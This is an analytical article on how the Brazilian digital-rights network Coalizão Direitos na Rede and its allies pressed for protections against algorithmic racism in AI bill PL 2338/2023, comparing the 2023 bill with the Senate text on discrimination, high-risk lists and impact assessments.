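# Algorithmic racism and the right to non-discrimination in Brazil's AI bill: the advocacy of Coalizão Direitos na Rede

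## The coalition, its allies and the bill

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, "Rights on the Net Coalition") is a network of more than 50 Brazilian civil society and academic organisations that defend digital rights. Since 2022 it has pressed Congress over Brazil's planned artificial intelligence law, especially PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, bill), which the Senate approved on 10 December 2024. Together with racial-justice, feminist and criminal-justice organisations, the coalition wants the law to address algorithmic racism, meaning the way automated systems can reproduce or deepen racial inequality whether or not anyone intends it. The bill still needs the approval of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, which had held hearings on it but had not voted by mid-November 2026.

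In 2021, 47 percent of Brazilians described themselves as *pardo* (mixed-race), 9.1 percent as *preto* (Black) and 43 percent as white. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) quote these figures in the technical note they wrote for the coalition about the bill. A system whose errors fall mainly on people who are not white can therefore harm more than half the population.

### Who acts in the coalition's name, and who acts beside it

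The coalition is older than the AI debate. When it wrote to the Senate on 30 June 2022, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) said it had 51 members and cited their part in two earlier laws, the Marco Civil da Internet (the basic statute on internet use) and the general data protection law. It listed its main themes as internet access, freedom of expression, data protection and privacy, and did not include racial equality.

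Member organisations do much of the coalition's drafting. Cynthia Picolo, a director of LAPIN (Laboratório de Políticas Públicas e Internet, a research and advocacy group), sent the 2022 submission, with copies to the coalition's executive secretariat and to IP.rec, a law and technology institute in Recife. Three people from LAPIN also wrote the August 2023 technical note, working through the bill's articles and setting their own wording beside the original. Two people from Me Representa, a group that promotes the political representation of women, Black people and LGBT people, reviewed the note before the coalition published it.

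Azevedo and colleagues cite the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take my face out of your sights") for evidence of wrongful arrests. The campaign calls for a complete ban on facial recognition in policing.

The fullest record of the wider alliance is an open letter to the Chamber, dated 10 December 2025. Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025) gives the text and the 49 signatories, including the coalition. Signing does not prove membership, but it shows which organisations were willing to act publicly on the bill. AqualtuneLab, a collective of Black lawyers and researchers who work on race and technology, is the clearest example of a Black-movement organisation among them. The women's organisations include Evangelicals for Gender Equality, the Women in Communication Association and a local branch of the Brazilian Women's Union. Rede de Justiça Criminal, a network of groups that work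 on criminal justice, and the Institute for the Defence of the Right to Defence (IDDD) also signed, and the letter relies on both for its claims about mistaken identification by facial recognition. Me Representa and IBCCRIM, the Brazilian institute of criminal sciences, did not sign.

The signatories extend well beyond rights groups to include screenwriters, film editors, composers, dubbing artists, journalists' associations and a trade body for digital businesses. That breadth visibly affected the letter's contents. In 2022 Coalizão Direitos na Rede had asked senators to keep an exception that would let developers mine protected texts and data, at least for research, development and innovation, and had argued that such mining does not harm authors. Three years later the coalition signed the letter's demand for fair payment to copyright holders whose works developers use in training. Wrongful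 arrests of Black people still come first in the letter, ahead of fraud, criminal justice, elections and copyright. But racism is one of several concerns in the letter, and a deputy could satisfy many of the signatories without addressing it.

### The earlier bill, PL 21-A/2020

In 2022, the coalition set out to stop a bill in the Senate. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck had introduced it in February 2020. On 29 September 2021, the Chamber passed a version by Deputy Luísa Canziani, its rapporteur (the member who writes the report and the text on which colleagues vote). The Chamber used its urgency procedure and, according to Azevedo and colleagues, gave the public little chance to take part.

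Their main complaint about PL 21-A/2020 is that it consisted mostly of principles for AI. It gave people few means of enforcing them, set few obligations for companies and created no system of oversight. It did not require algorithmic impact assessments, which document a system's risks to rights and the measures taken against them, and it did not try to ban discriminatory or exceptionally dangerous uses.

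The other large objection was that PL 21-A/2020 made fault-based liability the general rule. In Brazilian law, fault-based liability requires the injured person to show that the other side acted wrongly, while strict liability requires them to show only the damage and its cause. Under the bill's rule, someone turned down by a bank's credit model because of a pattern that tracks race would have to prove negligence in a system they cannot inspect and whose behaviour, as Azevedo and colleagues point out, even its developers often struggle to predict. This is a serious obstacle because such discrimination needs no intent, so there may be a clear harm but no culpable act that anyone can identify.

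The clause was somewhat softer than that summary suggests, because it was a guideline for later rules on liability and applied "unless the law provides otherwise", which left room for stricter rules in other laws. The coalition's 2022 submission also raised the clause in relation to competition law. A company accused of fixing prices could say that no director had known of or ordered the conduct, because an algorithm had made the decision. The coalition thought lawmakers should take that defence seriously, since some systems do act without explicit human instruction, and should rule it out in advance.

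Although critical of the Chamber's text, the coalition praised its clauses on free competition and wanted to keep the data-mining exception. It thought the definition of AI was too loose to work in law and questioned whether the statute needed one at all.

### The commission of jurists and the 2023 bill

After various critics objected to PL 21-A/2020, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco set up a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for it and two other AI bills. The commission began work on 17 February 2022 with 18 members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the legal scholar Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. It held public hearings and a seminar with foreign specialists, and took written contributions, including the coalition's. The coalition welcomed this opening but called it a late recognition that the debate had to be plural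 and include the country's different regions and sectors.

The commission delivered its draft in December 2022, and Pacheco introduced it as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. The coalition published a letter of support in June. Azevedo and colleagues, who cite that letter, write that the bill appealed because it combined regulation by degree of risk with a set of rights for the people affected, along with impact assessments, more transparency and ways to contest a system's results. They also asked readers not to treat it as a rival to the earlier proposals, although they wanted to keep little of PL 21-A/2020. They supported the new bill but thought that facial recognition, public security, the choice of supervisory authority and the list of forbidden uses all needed more work.

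That list and much of the later argument depend on two categories. The bill prohibits uses of AI that pose an *excessive risk* (the coalition often says "unacceptable risk"). It allows uses that pose a *high risk*, but only under extra duties, such as an algorithmic impact assessment.

For each technology, the advocates had to decide whether to ask for a ban or for safeguards. In 2022 the coalition had set out a prior question, which was how to determine whether a system is high-risk. The law can list sectors and intended uses, and treat a system as high-risk when both its sector and its use are on the list. Alternatively, each system can be assessed case by case through a series of questions. A list is predictable but can miss unforeseen harmful uses, which a case-by-case assessment can catch if the assessor thinks to look for racial effects. The coalition put uses that violate fundamental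 rights in themselves in a separate group, to which the idea of unacceptable risk applies.

### Through the Senate, 2023–2024

The Senate gave the bill to a temporary committee on AI, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Gomes presented a preliminary substitute, the April 2024 draft, on 24 April and revised it several times that year, so quotations from the 2024 bill need to specify the version. The Senate's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows him reading a revised version on 4 July 2024, the committee postponing its decision five days later, and further versions on 28 November, 3 December and 5 December.

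Other interest groups also sought to influence those drafts. On 4 September 2024 the committee held a hearing on self-regulation and good practice. Its five speakers included representatives of a technology industry council in Washington and of Brazil's National Confederation of Industry. Senators filed 198 amendments in committee. Gomes accepted more than two dozen in full and about twice as many in part.

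The committee approved Gomes's text on 5 December 2024. According to the news outlet Brasil de Fato, a deal between government and opposition made the approval possible, and Gomes removed some passages to secure that deal. The outlet describes a dispute over duties to protect the integrity of information and fight disinformation, not over race. The committee voted symbolically, without recording individual votes, so there is no roll call to help identify which members cared about the anti-discrimination clauses.

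Five days later the full Senate adopted the substitute with one drafting change, in Article 44. Four senators, Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta, recorded their opposition. The bill went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 in this version, which the following sections call the Senate text.

### In the Chamber since 2025

The Chamber created a special committee of 33 deputies. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who had handled the tax reform, as rapporteur. Congresso em Foco, a political news site, reported that Luísa Canziani would chair the committee. The coalition now had to make its case to a committee led by Canziani, who had written the version of PL 21-A/2020 it had opposed.

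The committee first met on 20 May 2025. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation that later signed the open letter, counts twelve public hearings between that day and 30 September, all but the first with outside speakers. The letter's signatories objected to the choice of speakers. They write that the hearing of 10 June had one woman, one person from a civil society organisation, and nobody who was Black or Indigenous, although most of the recorded mistaken identifications are of Black people. This is only one hearing, and the signatories give no count for the others. In the same passage, they commend the committee for a "qualified debate" but ask for equal numbers from each sector, or at least a balance.

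More urgently, they asked Ribeiro to release his report and leave time for analysis, so that they could check what he had changed in the Senate text. The committee was due to reach the last stages of its work plan by December 2025, and the signatories had not seen the text on which it would vote. A rapporteur can remove a protection by deleting a single line, and a group that first sees the deletion on the day of the vote has almost no chance of reversing it.

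The committee ended the year without a vote, although Ribeiro had said he would hold one, according to Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025). In early June 2026 Motta set a new timetable, with a committee vote by 9 June and a full Chamber vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). He dropped the plan on 9 June. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that he gave three reasons to reporters: Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and Motta himself wanted to talk to the Senate first. The bill goes back to the Senate if the Chamber amends it, so deputies have reason to find out beforehand which changes senators would accept.

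By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October general election, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals now attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). After the election, President Lula's government made AI regulation a priority for the rest of the year, but the bill was still awaiting a vote on 19 November, when Jornal de Brasília published *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026).

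The Chamber did pass a separate technology bill soon afterwards, which is easy to confuse with PL 2338/2023. Panho (2026) describes it on 3 December in *Câmara aprova regulação econômica das big techs*. The bill deals with the market power of large technology companies and could place them under the competition authority, Cade.

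## What the advocates meant by algorithmic racism, and their evidence

The coalition relies largely on Tarcízio Silva for its idea of algorithmic racism. Silva, a researcher and coalition member, wrote *Racismo Algorítmico* (2022), the first Brazilian book on the subject. His slides for a hearing of the Senate's AI committee, *Inteligência Artificial Responsável*, repeat the book's definition. He defines algorithmic racism as the way technologies, and the ideas people hold about technology, sort people by race in a world shaped by white supremacy. This sorting leaves minoritised groups worse off in social standing, resources and exposure to violence. He calls this "an additional layer of structural racism" and adds that it makes racial exploitation harder to see.

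### How the concept differs from prejudice and statistical bias

A bank clerk who turns Black customers away because he dislikes them acts from individual prejudice. If the bank instead lends only to property owners, in a city where Black families own less property, Black customers will get fewer loans even if no clerk dislikes them. This is structural racism, a term the legal philosopher Silvio Almeida did much to popularise in Brazil. If the bank builds the same criterion into a credit model, the model applies it to every applicant at once, and those it rejects may never learn what the criterion was. Tarcízio Silva uses the term "algorithmic racism" for existing racial inequality that algorithms extend and make harder to see.

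Statisticians call a prediction biased when it errs systematically in one direction. Statistical bias may have nothing to do with race, and an unbiased prediction can still deepen racial inequality, as an American health-care case described below shows. A company that reports equal accuracy for all groups has therefore addressed only part of the accusation of algorithmic racism.

Brasil de Fato lists facial recognition, photo filters and credit models among the book's subjects. The concept also covers rules that people write. The reviewer Anderson Fontes da Silva (2023), in *Racismo Algorítmico*, retells an example from Facebook. After an attack in London, the network left up a post in which a US congressman urged people to hunt and kill Muslims, but it acted against the Black Lives Matter activist Didi Delgado for writing that all white people are racist. In 2017, ProPublica traced the difference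 to Facebook's moderation rules, which protected whole races and religions but not subgroups, and the congressman had written of "radicalized" Muslims. The rules looked the same for everyone, but human moderators applied them, so the example stretches the word "algorithmic".

This breadth is a problem for legislators. Because the definition takes white supremacy as its premise, regulators cannot use it to determine whether a particular system is racist. Someone still has to choose what to compare between groups, such as false matches, refused loans or hours of care, and decide how large a gap is too large.

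### The feedback argument

The coalition begins its case for regulating more than data with institutions. Azevedo and colleagues write that police databases of wanted people have a racist history, and that systems which use such records continue that history. Some systems learn from unequal records, as when a hiring program trained on a firm's past choices favours people like those the firm used to hire. Others only act on the records, so even a camera that matched every face perfectly would still search only for the people the police had put on the list.

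The results are then added to the police records. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have 100 offences a year, but the police record 60 in the first and 40 in the second because the first gets 60 percent of the patrols. A program that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send 60 percent to the first neighbourhood again. Every year the records will seem to justify this split, even though both neighbourhoods have the same number of offences. If the program instead concentrates patrols where recorded crime is highest, the gap in recorded crime will widen.

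Correcting the old figures to 50 and 50 would not keep the next year's records equal if officers still stopped people more readily in the first neighbourhood. Azevedo and colleagues therefore want the law to apply from a system's conception, and propose a legal definition of its "life cycle" that runs from planning and training through use and later changes to disposal. They also want the supervisory authority to audit systems despite trade secrets. Auditors could check whether staff really review decisions, whether the training data contain racist patterns, or how accurate the outputs are.

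Tarcízio Silva would require developers to show that a high-risk system does not infringe rights before it comes into use. Their impact assessment would have to cover the system's purpose and setting, the sector's usual practices and the groups affected, as well as the model and its data.

The argument is sound where a system's decisions determine what gets recorded. It does not apply to every racial error. A photo filter that lightens skin, for example, does not necessarily produce the data for the next filter. The evidence for the loop is also weaker than the argument. Azevedo and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the European Union's rights agency, which used a computer simulation to study feedback in policing. They do not cite a Brazilian system that researchers followed through several rounds of the loop.

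### Allies who widened the frame

Tarcízio Silva and Fernanda Rodrigues, head of research at the Institute for Research on Internet and Society in Belo Horizonte, moved the discussion beyond individual systems. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Racial Discrimination in Brazil* (Silva and Silva 2024, where Rodrigues uses her full surname) collects contributions for a United Nations report on AI and racism. One contributor, Ana Bárbara Gomes Pereira, writes about internet access. Among poorer Brazilians, 42 percent of Black people can use only the applications that their phone plan exempts from data charges, such as WhatsApp, compared with 38 percent of others. In São Paulo, wealthy Itaim Bibi has 49 mobile antennas per square kilometre, while the most populous district of the eastern zone has 1.31. Although these figures do not concern AI, they matter to an AI law because a right to contest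 decisions online is of little use to people whose data runs out before the end of the month.

Silva and Silva also point out that the Senate's commission of jurists had no Black members. Tarcízio Silva, writing for the Mozilla Foundation, suggested that this might explain why the commission's draft lacked an anti-racist commitment. Outside groups raised the subject. Juristas Negras, a group of Black women jurists, reminded the commission of Brazil's constitutional commitments against direct and indirect discrimination. Mulheres na Privacidade, a network of women in the privacy field, objected to companies using trade secrets to avoid scrutiny.

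The federal government has since adopted some of this language. According to Silva and Silva, it mentions discrimination embedded in algorithms in its plan for 2024–2027, and warns in its programme for Black youth that AI can reproduce colonial patterns. Rodrigues and Tarcízio Silva both gave presentations for the Ministério da Igualdade Racial's *Racismo na Internet*, a report on digital policy. Yet governments of the left and the right continue to support facial recognition in public places.

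Black feminist thought contributed the idea of intersectionality, which concerns the harms that arise when disadvantages linked to race, gender and other factors combine. In Brasil de Fato, Caroline Coelho and Atahualpa Blanchet apply it to recruitment. A program that gives extra points for universities or former employers where few Black women have studied or worked will rank white men above Black women, even if it doesn't use race or sex as a criterion. Names and addresses can have the same effect. Coelho and Blanchet do not name the studies behind their explanation.

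In a joint submission of 9 May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five allies told Senator Gomes that facial recognition is more likely to make mistakes with Black people, especially Black women. They asked for an intersectional perspective in a passage about autonomous weapons, where they feared that racist errors could be devastating. Such a perspective matters because a system may have a tolerable error rate for women overall and for Black people overall and still fail Black women badly. In his Mozilla Foundation article, Tarcízio Silva wanted the same perspective to guide the bill's risk categories.

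Some of the legal writing draws on an older Brazilian tradition. The philosopher and anthropologist Lélia Gonzalez, who analysed racism and sexism together in the 1980s, coined *amefricanidade* for the shared experience of Black and Indigenous peoples in the Americas. The legal scholar Bianca Kremer used that idea in her doctoral research on algorithms and racial bias. Adilson Moreira approaches the subject through anti-discrimination law. Silva and Silva cite him among jurists who reject replacing careful deliberation about individuals with algorithms, because doing so can be discriminatory.

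Azevedo and colleagues warn that generative AI could deepen "epistemicide", another term from this tradition, meaning the destruction of a people's knowledge. The philosopher Sueli Carneiro had used it to describe how Brazilian institutions deny Black people recognition as producers of knowledge. The warning concerns training data, most of which comes from Europe and North America. Even if a model's answers were polite to everyone, they could leave out what quilombola communities, founded by people who escaped slavery, know about their own land.

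### Gender Shades and the problem of fit

Azevedo and colleagues open their case with *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which they describe as showing that facial recognition works best for white men. The study tested a narrower task, classifying faces as male or female, on products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries and labelled each by skin type and gender. None of the products misclassified more than 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8 percent for Microsoft, 34.5 percent for Face++ and 34.7 percent for IBM.

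Police facial recognition compares a face with a list and reports possible matches, whereas *Gender Shades* tested programs that classify faces by gender. A program can mistake a woman for a man and still match two pictures of her correctly, so the study's error rates do not predict how often the police will stop the wrong person. The rates were also out of date by 2018, when Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 percent and IBM's to 17 percent. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Classificação de Riscos* (2025) nevertheless cites the original study to support a ban on police facial recognition.

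The coalition could have used stronger evidence from a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested how accurately 189 programs matched faces. When comparing one photograph with another, many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. In database searches, African American women had the highest rates of false matches, as the intersectional argument would lead one to expect. But the programs differed greatly, and some of the most accurate showed little or no gap between groups in database searches. The results therefore support testing each product more strongly than they support assuming that all products fail.

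*Gender Shades* sorted people by skin type rather than by American racial categories, which suits Brazil, where nearly half the population identifies as *pardo*.

### Health care, cropped photographs and chatbots

The study that best supports the coalition's argument about design comes from American health care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published the full study in *Science* in 2019, and Azevedo and colleagues cite an early conference version. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The hospital used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs and treated high costs as a sign of great need.

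The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent.

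The harm came from choosing the wrong thing to predict, not from false data or the use of race as an input, so checking the dataset for errors would have missed it. A feedback loop could also form, since patients who receive less care cost less and then score lower, although the study did not follow one over time. Brazil's public health service pays for care differently from American insurers, so the study's figures do not apply there, but the same mechanism could operate wherever a planner measures need by past use of services that Black patients find harder to reach.

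Twitter's image cropping did slight harm compared with a wrongful arrest, but it is good evidence for outside scrutiny. Users noticed that the automatic preview often showed white faces rather than Black ones, and complained that it focused on women's bodies. Azevedo and colleagues say that independent researchers later confirmed the complaints, and they use the case to argue that outsiders should be able to audit systems. In a test published in 2021, Twitter's own researchers paired pictures of Black and white people and found a 4 percent departure from equal treatment in favour of white people, rising to 7 percent when both people were women. They found no general tendency to crop to women's bodies. About 3 images in 100 were cropped away from the head, often to something like the number on a sports shirt. The company then dropped automatic cropping for most photographs.

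Azevedo and colleagues also give the example of self-driving cars that had trouble detecting Black pedestrians. They cite a 2019 study by Benjamin Wilson and colleagues, who found that image-recognition models detected darker-skinned pedestrians about five percentage points less accurately on average. Wilson and colleagues tested research models, not any manufacturer's car.

In *A Inteligência Artificial já está afetando a todos* (2024), a leaflet urging Congress to pass the bill, Coalizão Direitos na Rede writes that ChatGPT and Google reproduced racist ideas about the health of non-white people. The coalition's source is a 2023 study in *npj Digital Medicine* by Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues, who put nine questions to four chatbots, five times each. All four sometimes repeated discredited claims about race.

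One question concerned a formula that doctors use to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Older American versions multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.16 or 1.21, which made their kidneys look healthier and could delay a referral to a specialist or a place on a transplant list. In 2021 the main US kidney organisations recommended a version without race. The coalition's leaflet does not mention the formula, and the formula is not machine learning, because people chose the multiplier. It is relevant because the chatbots learned it from medical texts and kept repeating it after specialists had abandoned it.

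The leaflet is less reliable on another case. The coalition writes that an insurer's system denied treatment to 90 percent of its elderly customers, but the article it links to describes a lawsuit that alleged a 90 percent error rate. A hostile deputy could use this mistake to dismiss the leaflet's better evidence.

### Credit and the Brazilian record

The coalition most needs Brazilian data on credit. Azevedo and colleagues write that credit models have discriminated and refer to Tarcízio Silva's book. Two years later, Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked deputies to put credit scoring back on the bill's high-risk list, saying that studies show a serious danger of unfair discrimination, but it did not name the studies. A convincing study would compare Black and white applicants with similar finances and check whether the scores underestimate how reliably Black borrowers repay. Such a study is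 hard to do from outside a bank, partly because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

The coalition has a good answer to this weakness, which is that high-risk status would require an assessment rather than a ban. Someone refused a loan can lose a home or a business, so it is reasonable to require an assessment before anyone has proved discrimination. The assessment would also supply some of the missing evidence. A ban would need stronger proof or a different kind of argument.

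The coalition cites collections of cases as proof that harm is already happening in Brazil. Tarcízio Silva's Timeline of Algorithmic Racism grew out of his doctoral research, and Brasil de Fato reports that it includes what he calls racial microaggressions online. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Rol de Direitos*, an August 2025 briefing for deputies, cites the timeline and two international incident databases to show that the harms have real victims. Such lists can establish that a kind of harm occurs and point researchers to it, but they cannot show how common it is, because they include only failures that someone noticed and reported and do not record how many times a system was used.

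Recent Brazilian research fills part of that gap for policing. Alongside *Gender Shades*, Coalizão Direitos na Rede cites a 2025 national survey of police facial recognition and a 2024 study of how transparent these projects are, both from CESeC, a research centre on public security in Rio de Janeiro. Unlike the American laboratory tests, these studies are directly relevant to oversight in Brazil because they cover where the police use the technology and who is accountable for it.

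Tarcízio Silva also reminded senators that producing the missing figures is partly the state's job. The Inter-American Convention against Racism, to which Brazil is a party, commits governments to research racial discrimination and to collect and publish data on its victims.

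## The right to non-discrimination and the protection of vulnerable groups

The 2023 bill supplied a legal test for identifying discriminatory systems, which Tarcízio Silva's concept of algorithmic racism does not provide. Article 4, VI, defines discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference whose purpose or effect is to deny or restrict a person's equal enjoyment of rights because of personal characteristics such as race, colour or ethnicity, gender, socio-economic class or religion. Since a harmful effect is enough, nobody has to prove that a company meant to discriminate.

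Under Article 4, VII, indirect discrimination occurs when a rule, practice or criterion that looks neutral disadvantages people from a particular group, or could do so, unless it has a reasonable and legitimate aim or justification in light of the right to equality and other fundamental rights. The wording closely follows the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has the rank of a constitutional amendment in Brazil. Azevedo and colleagues, who rewrote much of the bill for the coalition, did not change either definition.

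Article 5, V, of the bill, *PL 2338/2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), gives people affected by AI a right to non-discrimination and to the correction of "direct, indirect, illegal or abusive" discriminatory biases. Article 12 provides for fair and equal treatment and forbids systems that may discriminate, including through disproportionate effects linked to race. As the law firm Campos Thomaz noted in *Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), companies could still treat individuals or groups differently if they had a reasonable and legitimate justification.

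### An invented example: postcodes and loans

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from Black people and 1,000 from white people. Its model uses postcodes, and refuses half of the applicants from the outskirts of the city but only a tenth of those from the centre. 700 of the Black applicants and 200 of the white applicants live on the outskirts. The model therefore refuses 380 Black applicants (350 from the outskirts and 30 from the centre) and 180 white applicants (100 and 80). Black and white neighbours have the same chance of a loan, but overall the model refuses 38 percent of Black applicants and 18 percent of white applicants.

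Under the 2023 bill, a lender's use of postcodes to assess applicants is indirect discrimination unless it is justified, because postcodes look neutral but put Black applicants at a disadvantage. The lender might argue that people on the outskirts default more often. Limiting losses is a legitimate aim, but using postcodes to do it must also be reasonable. If the lender could use income and repayment history instead, and defaults would rise only from 5 to 5.2 percent of loans, a judge would have good grounds to reject the justification. The lender would have a much stronger case if defaults would rise to 9 percent. The bill does not say how large a gap or saving is decisive, so regulators and courts would have to decide.

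If the lender lost, it would have to correct the model. Not all 380 people would then be entitled to a loan, since some would still be refused on income alone.

### What the coalition asked for in August 2023

Azevedo and colleagues wanted Article 2, which lists the law's foundations, to include the protection of children, adolescents, older people, people with disabilities "and other vulnerable groups". They did not name Black people in the clause, but one of their reasons for it was the history of marginalisation. A foundation imposes no duty on companies, but it can guide how the law is interpreted. For example, a regulator writing rules on credit could cite it when requiring lenders to compare refusals by race.

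They also asked for a principle recognising every natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company) as vulnerable. Anyone subject to an automated decision would be presumed vulnerable, and the other side could not dispute this, whereas companies would have to show their vulnerability case by case. A person refused a loan would not need to prove that she lacked the knowledge to understand the lender's model. Brazilian consumer law already treats consumers as vulnerable, but a judge applies a further test before shifting the burden of proof to the company. The principle alone would therefore not oblige the lender to prove its model fair. It also does not address race specifically, because a white executive would benefit from the same presumption as a Black domestic worker.

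The proposed definition of an "affected group" bears more directly on racial discrimination. It would cover people affected directly or indirectly by an AI decision, and Azevedo and colleagues linked it to the protection of collective rights. A refused applicant sees only her own case, and the gap between 38 and 18 percent shows up only when somebody compares whole groups. An organisation could bring that comparison to court on the group's behalf. The definition would also help people who never chose to deal with AI. Article 7 of the 2023 bill provided for informing people before they contracted or used a system, but a bank's customer does neither when the bank runs a credit model on her.

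Someone must still obtain the 2,000 files, so the coalition proposed giving the supervisory authority three powers. It could audit systems itself, order a company to commission an independent external audit, and accredit research institutions to access audit data. The coalition says in its note that audits should go ahead regardless of industrial secrets, but its draft clause would let auditors demand confidential information only when they strictly needed it to check compliance and the authority had well-founded suspicions of a violation. Auditors would also have to keep the information confidential. This compromise is reasonable, but the authority might need evidence of discrimination before it could see the data that would reveal it.

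### Why the high-risk list matters

The 2023 bill would have given people the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human participation regardless of the system's risk category. The Senate text reserves explanation, contestation and human review for high-risk systems. The list of high-risk systems now determines much of what an individual can demand, as well as what a company must do.

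When a recruitment program ranks candidates, a rejected candidate cannot see how it ranked the others. If the program is high-risk, the employer must check its results for unlawful discrimination, and the candidate can ask for an explanation and a human review. Someone who loses a welfare benefit may have no other income while she appeals. In health care, an unfair system can delay a patient's treatment without her ever learning that a computer ranked her. The coalition has little Brazilian evidence on credit, but the high-risk list would require lenders to produce some.

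The April 2024 draft replaced the list with criteria that regulators would use to identify high-risk systems, but these protect nobody until a regulator applies them. In May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its allies asked for part of the original list to be restored alongside the criteria. In its *Análise do substitutivo ao PL 2338/23* (2024), the consumer-protection institute Idec called the absence of credit scoring a gap in the draft.

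### What the Senate kept and changed

The coalition got the structure it wanted, with a list in Article 14 of the Senate text and criteria for extending it in Article 15. The table compares the main provisions with the 2023 bill. The Senate's wording comes from the substitute that Gomes presented in *Complementação de Voto*, his supplementary report of 3 December 2024. In the version the committee approved two days later, he also accepted an amendment leaving rules on the circulation of online content to separate legislation.

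| Subject | 2023 bill | Senate text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Art. 4, VI: names race among other characteristics | Art. 4, XI: "personal characteristics"; must be abusive or illicit | Weakened |
| Indirect discrimination | Art. 4, VII: unless reasonably and legitimately justified | Art. 4, XII: only if the criterion is abusive or illicit | Weakened |
| Correction of biases | Art. 5, V: direct, indirect, illegal or abusive | Art. 5, III: illegal or abusive, whether direct or indirect | Reworded, narrower |
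| Detailed article on non-discrimination | Art. 12 | None in the chapter on rights | Dropped |
| Vulnerable groups as a foundation | None | Art. 2, XIV | Added |
| Affected person or group | No definition | Art. 4, XIV | Added |
| Explanation and contestation | Art. 5, II–III: any risk level | Art. 6, I–II: high risk only | Weakened |
| Preliminary risk assessment | Art. 13: compulsory | Art. 12: voluntary | Weakened |
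| Algorithmic impact assessment | Art. 22: high risk | Art. 25: high risk, with looser rules | Kept, weakened |
| Credit scoring as high risk | Art. 17, V | Not in art. 14 | Dropped |
| Employment as high risk | Art. 17, III | Art. 14, III: no mention of allocating tasks | Narrowed |
| Benefits and essential services as high risk | Art. 17, IV | Art. 14, IV | Kept |
| Health as high risk | Art. 17, IX: health applications in general | Art. 14, VIII: diagnosis and procedures, if the risk is relevant | Narrowed |
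| Workers in the opening articles | Art. 2, V: respect for labour rights | Arts. 2, VI, and 3, I: value of human work, protection of workers | Reworded |

The new definition of indirect discrimination is the most serious loss. In the invented case, the lender would no longer need a good reason for using postcodes. The applicant would have to show that using them was abusive or illicit, and the definition includes no test for whether a criterion is abusive. This requirement is close to circular, because people turn to a discrimination law to find out which criteria are unlawful.

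A court could still hold that a criterion without a reasonable justification is illicit, because the Inter-American Convention keeps the older test and outranks ordinary statutes. But the applicant would need a lawyer to make that case, whereas the 2023 bill put the test in the statute. In its *Nota Técnica PL 2338 Regulação IA*, CGI.br, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, praises the Senate text for including indirect discrimination, which it calls fundamental because AI can have unforeseen effects. Keeping the concept is good, but the current wording gives the applicant much weaker protection.

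Removing race from the definition probably has little legal effect, because race is a personal characteristic and the old list only gave examples. But the removal is a political loss for advocates who wanted the law to treat racism as a central problem.

The coalition had more success on vulnerability. Protecting vulnerable groups became a foundation of the law, and the law's definition of an affected group is slightly broader than the coalition's proposal because it covers the effects of a system, not only those of its decisions. Article 11 allows collective lawsuits. Article 4, XVII, defines vulnerability as an aggravated imbalance of information or power, and lists ethnic, social and economic conditions among its possible causes. Under Article 15, III, a significant effect on a vulnerable group is a reason to classify a new use as high-risk. The Senate did not adopt the presumption that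 every individual is vulnerable.

#### Assessments that companies can skip

In a preliminary assessment, a company checks which risk category its own system belongs to. Gomes wrote that he had loosened the assessment rules considerably to respect and encourage economic freedom, and had made the preliminary assessment good practice instead of an obligation. The assessment remains compulsory for generative AI, according to *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a Câmara dos Deputados slide presentation on the Senate text.

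The change also weakens the full impact assessment, which is still compulsory for high-risk systems. A company that never checks its system's risk category may not realise, or may not admit, that it must do one. Regulators can demand a preliminary assessment, reclassify a system or order an impact assessment, but only if they know the system exists. Companies that voluntarily do a preliminary assessment can receive more favourable treatment if the authority later punishes them.

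Public bodies have stricter duties. Article 23 requires them to publish the preliminary assessments of their high-risk systems and to stop using a system if they cannot remove or substantially reduce the risks identified in its impact assessment. These duties could matter a great deal for welfare benefits.

#### Credit, health and work

Gomes does not explain in his report why credit scoring is missing from the list. An applicant who is refused credit still has the right to have unlawful bias corrected, which applies at every risk level, but she cannot use the AI bill to demand an explanation or a human review. The general data protection law lets her request a review of a fully automated credit decision, though not necessarily by a person.

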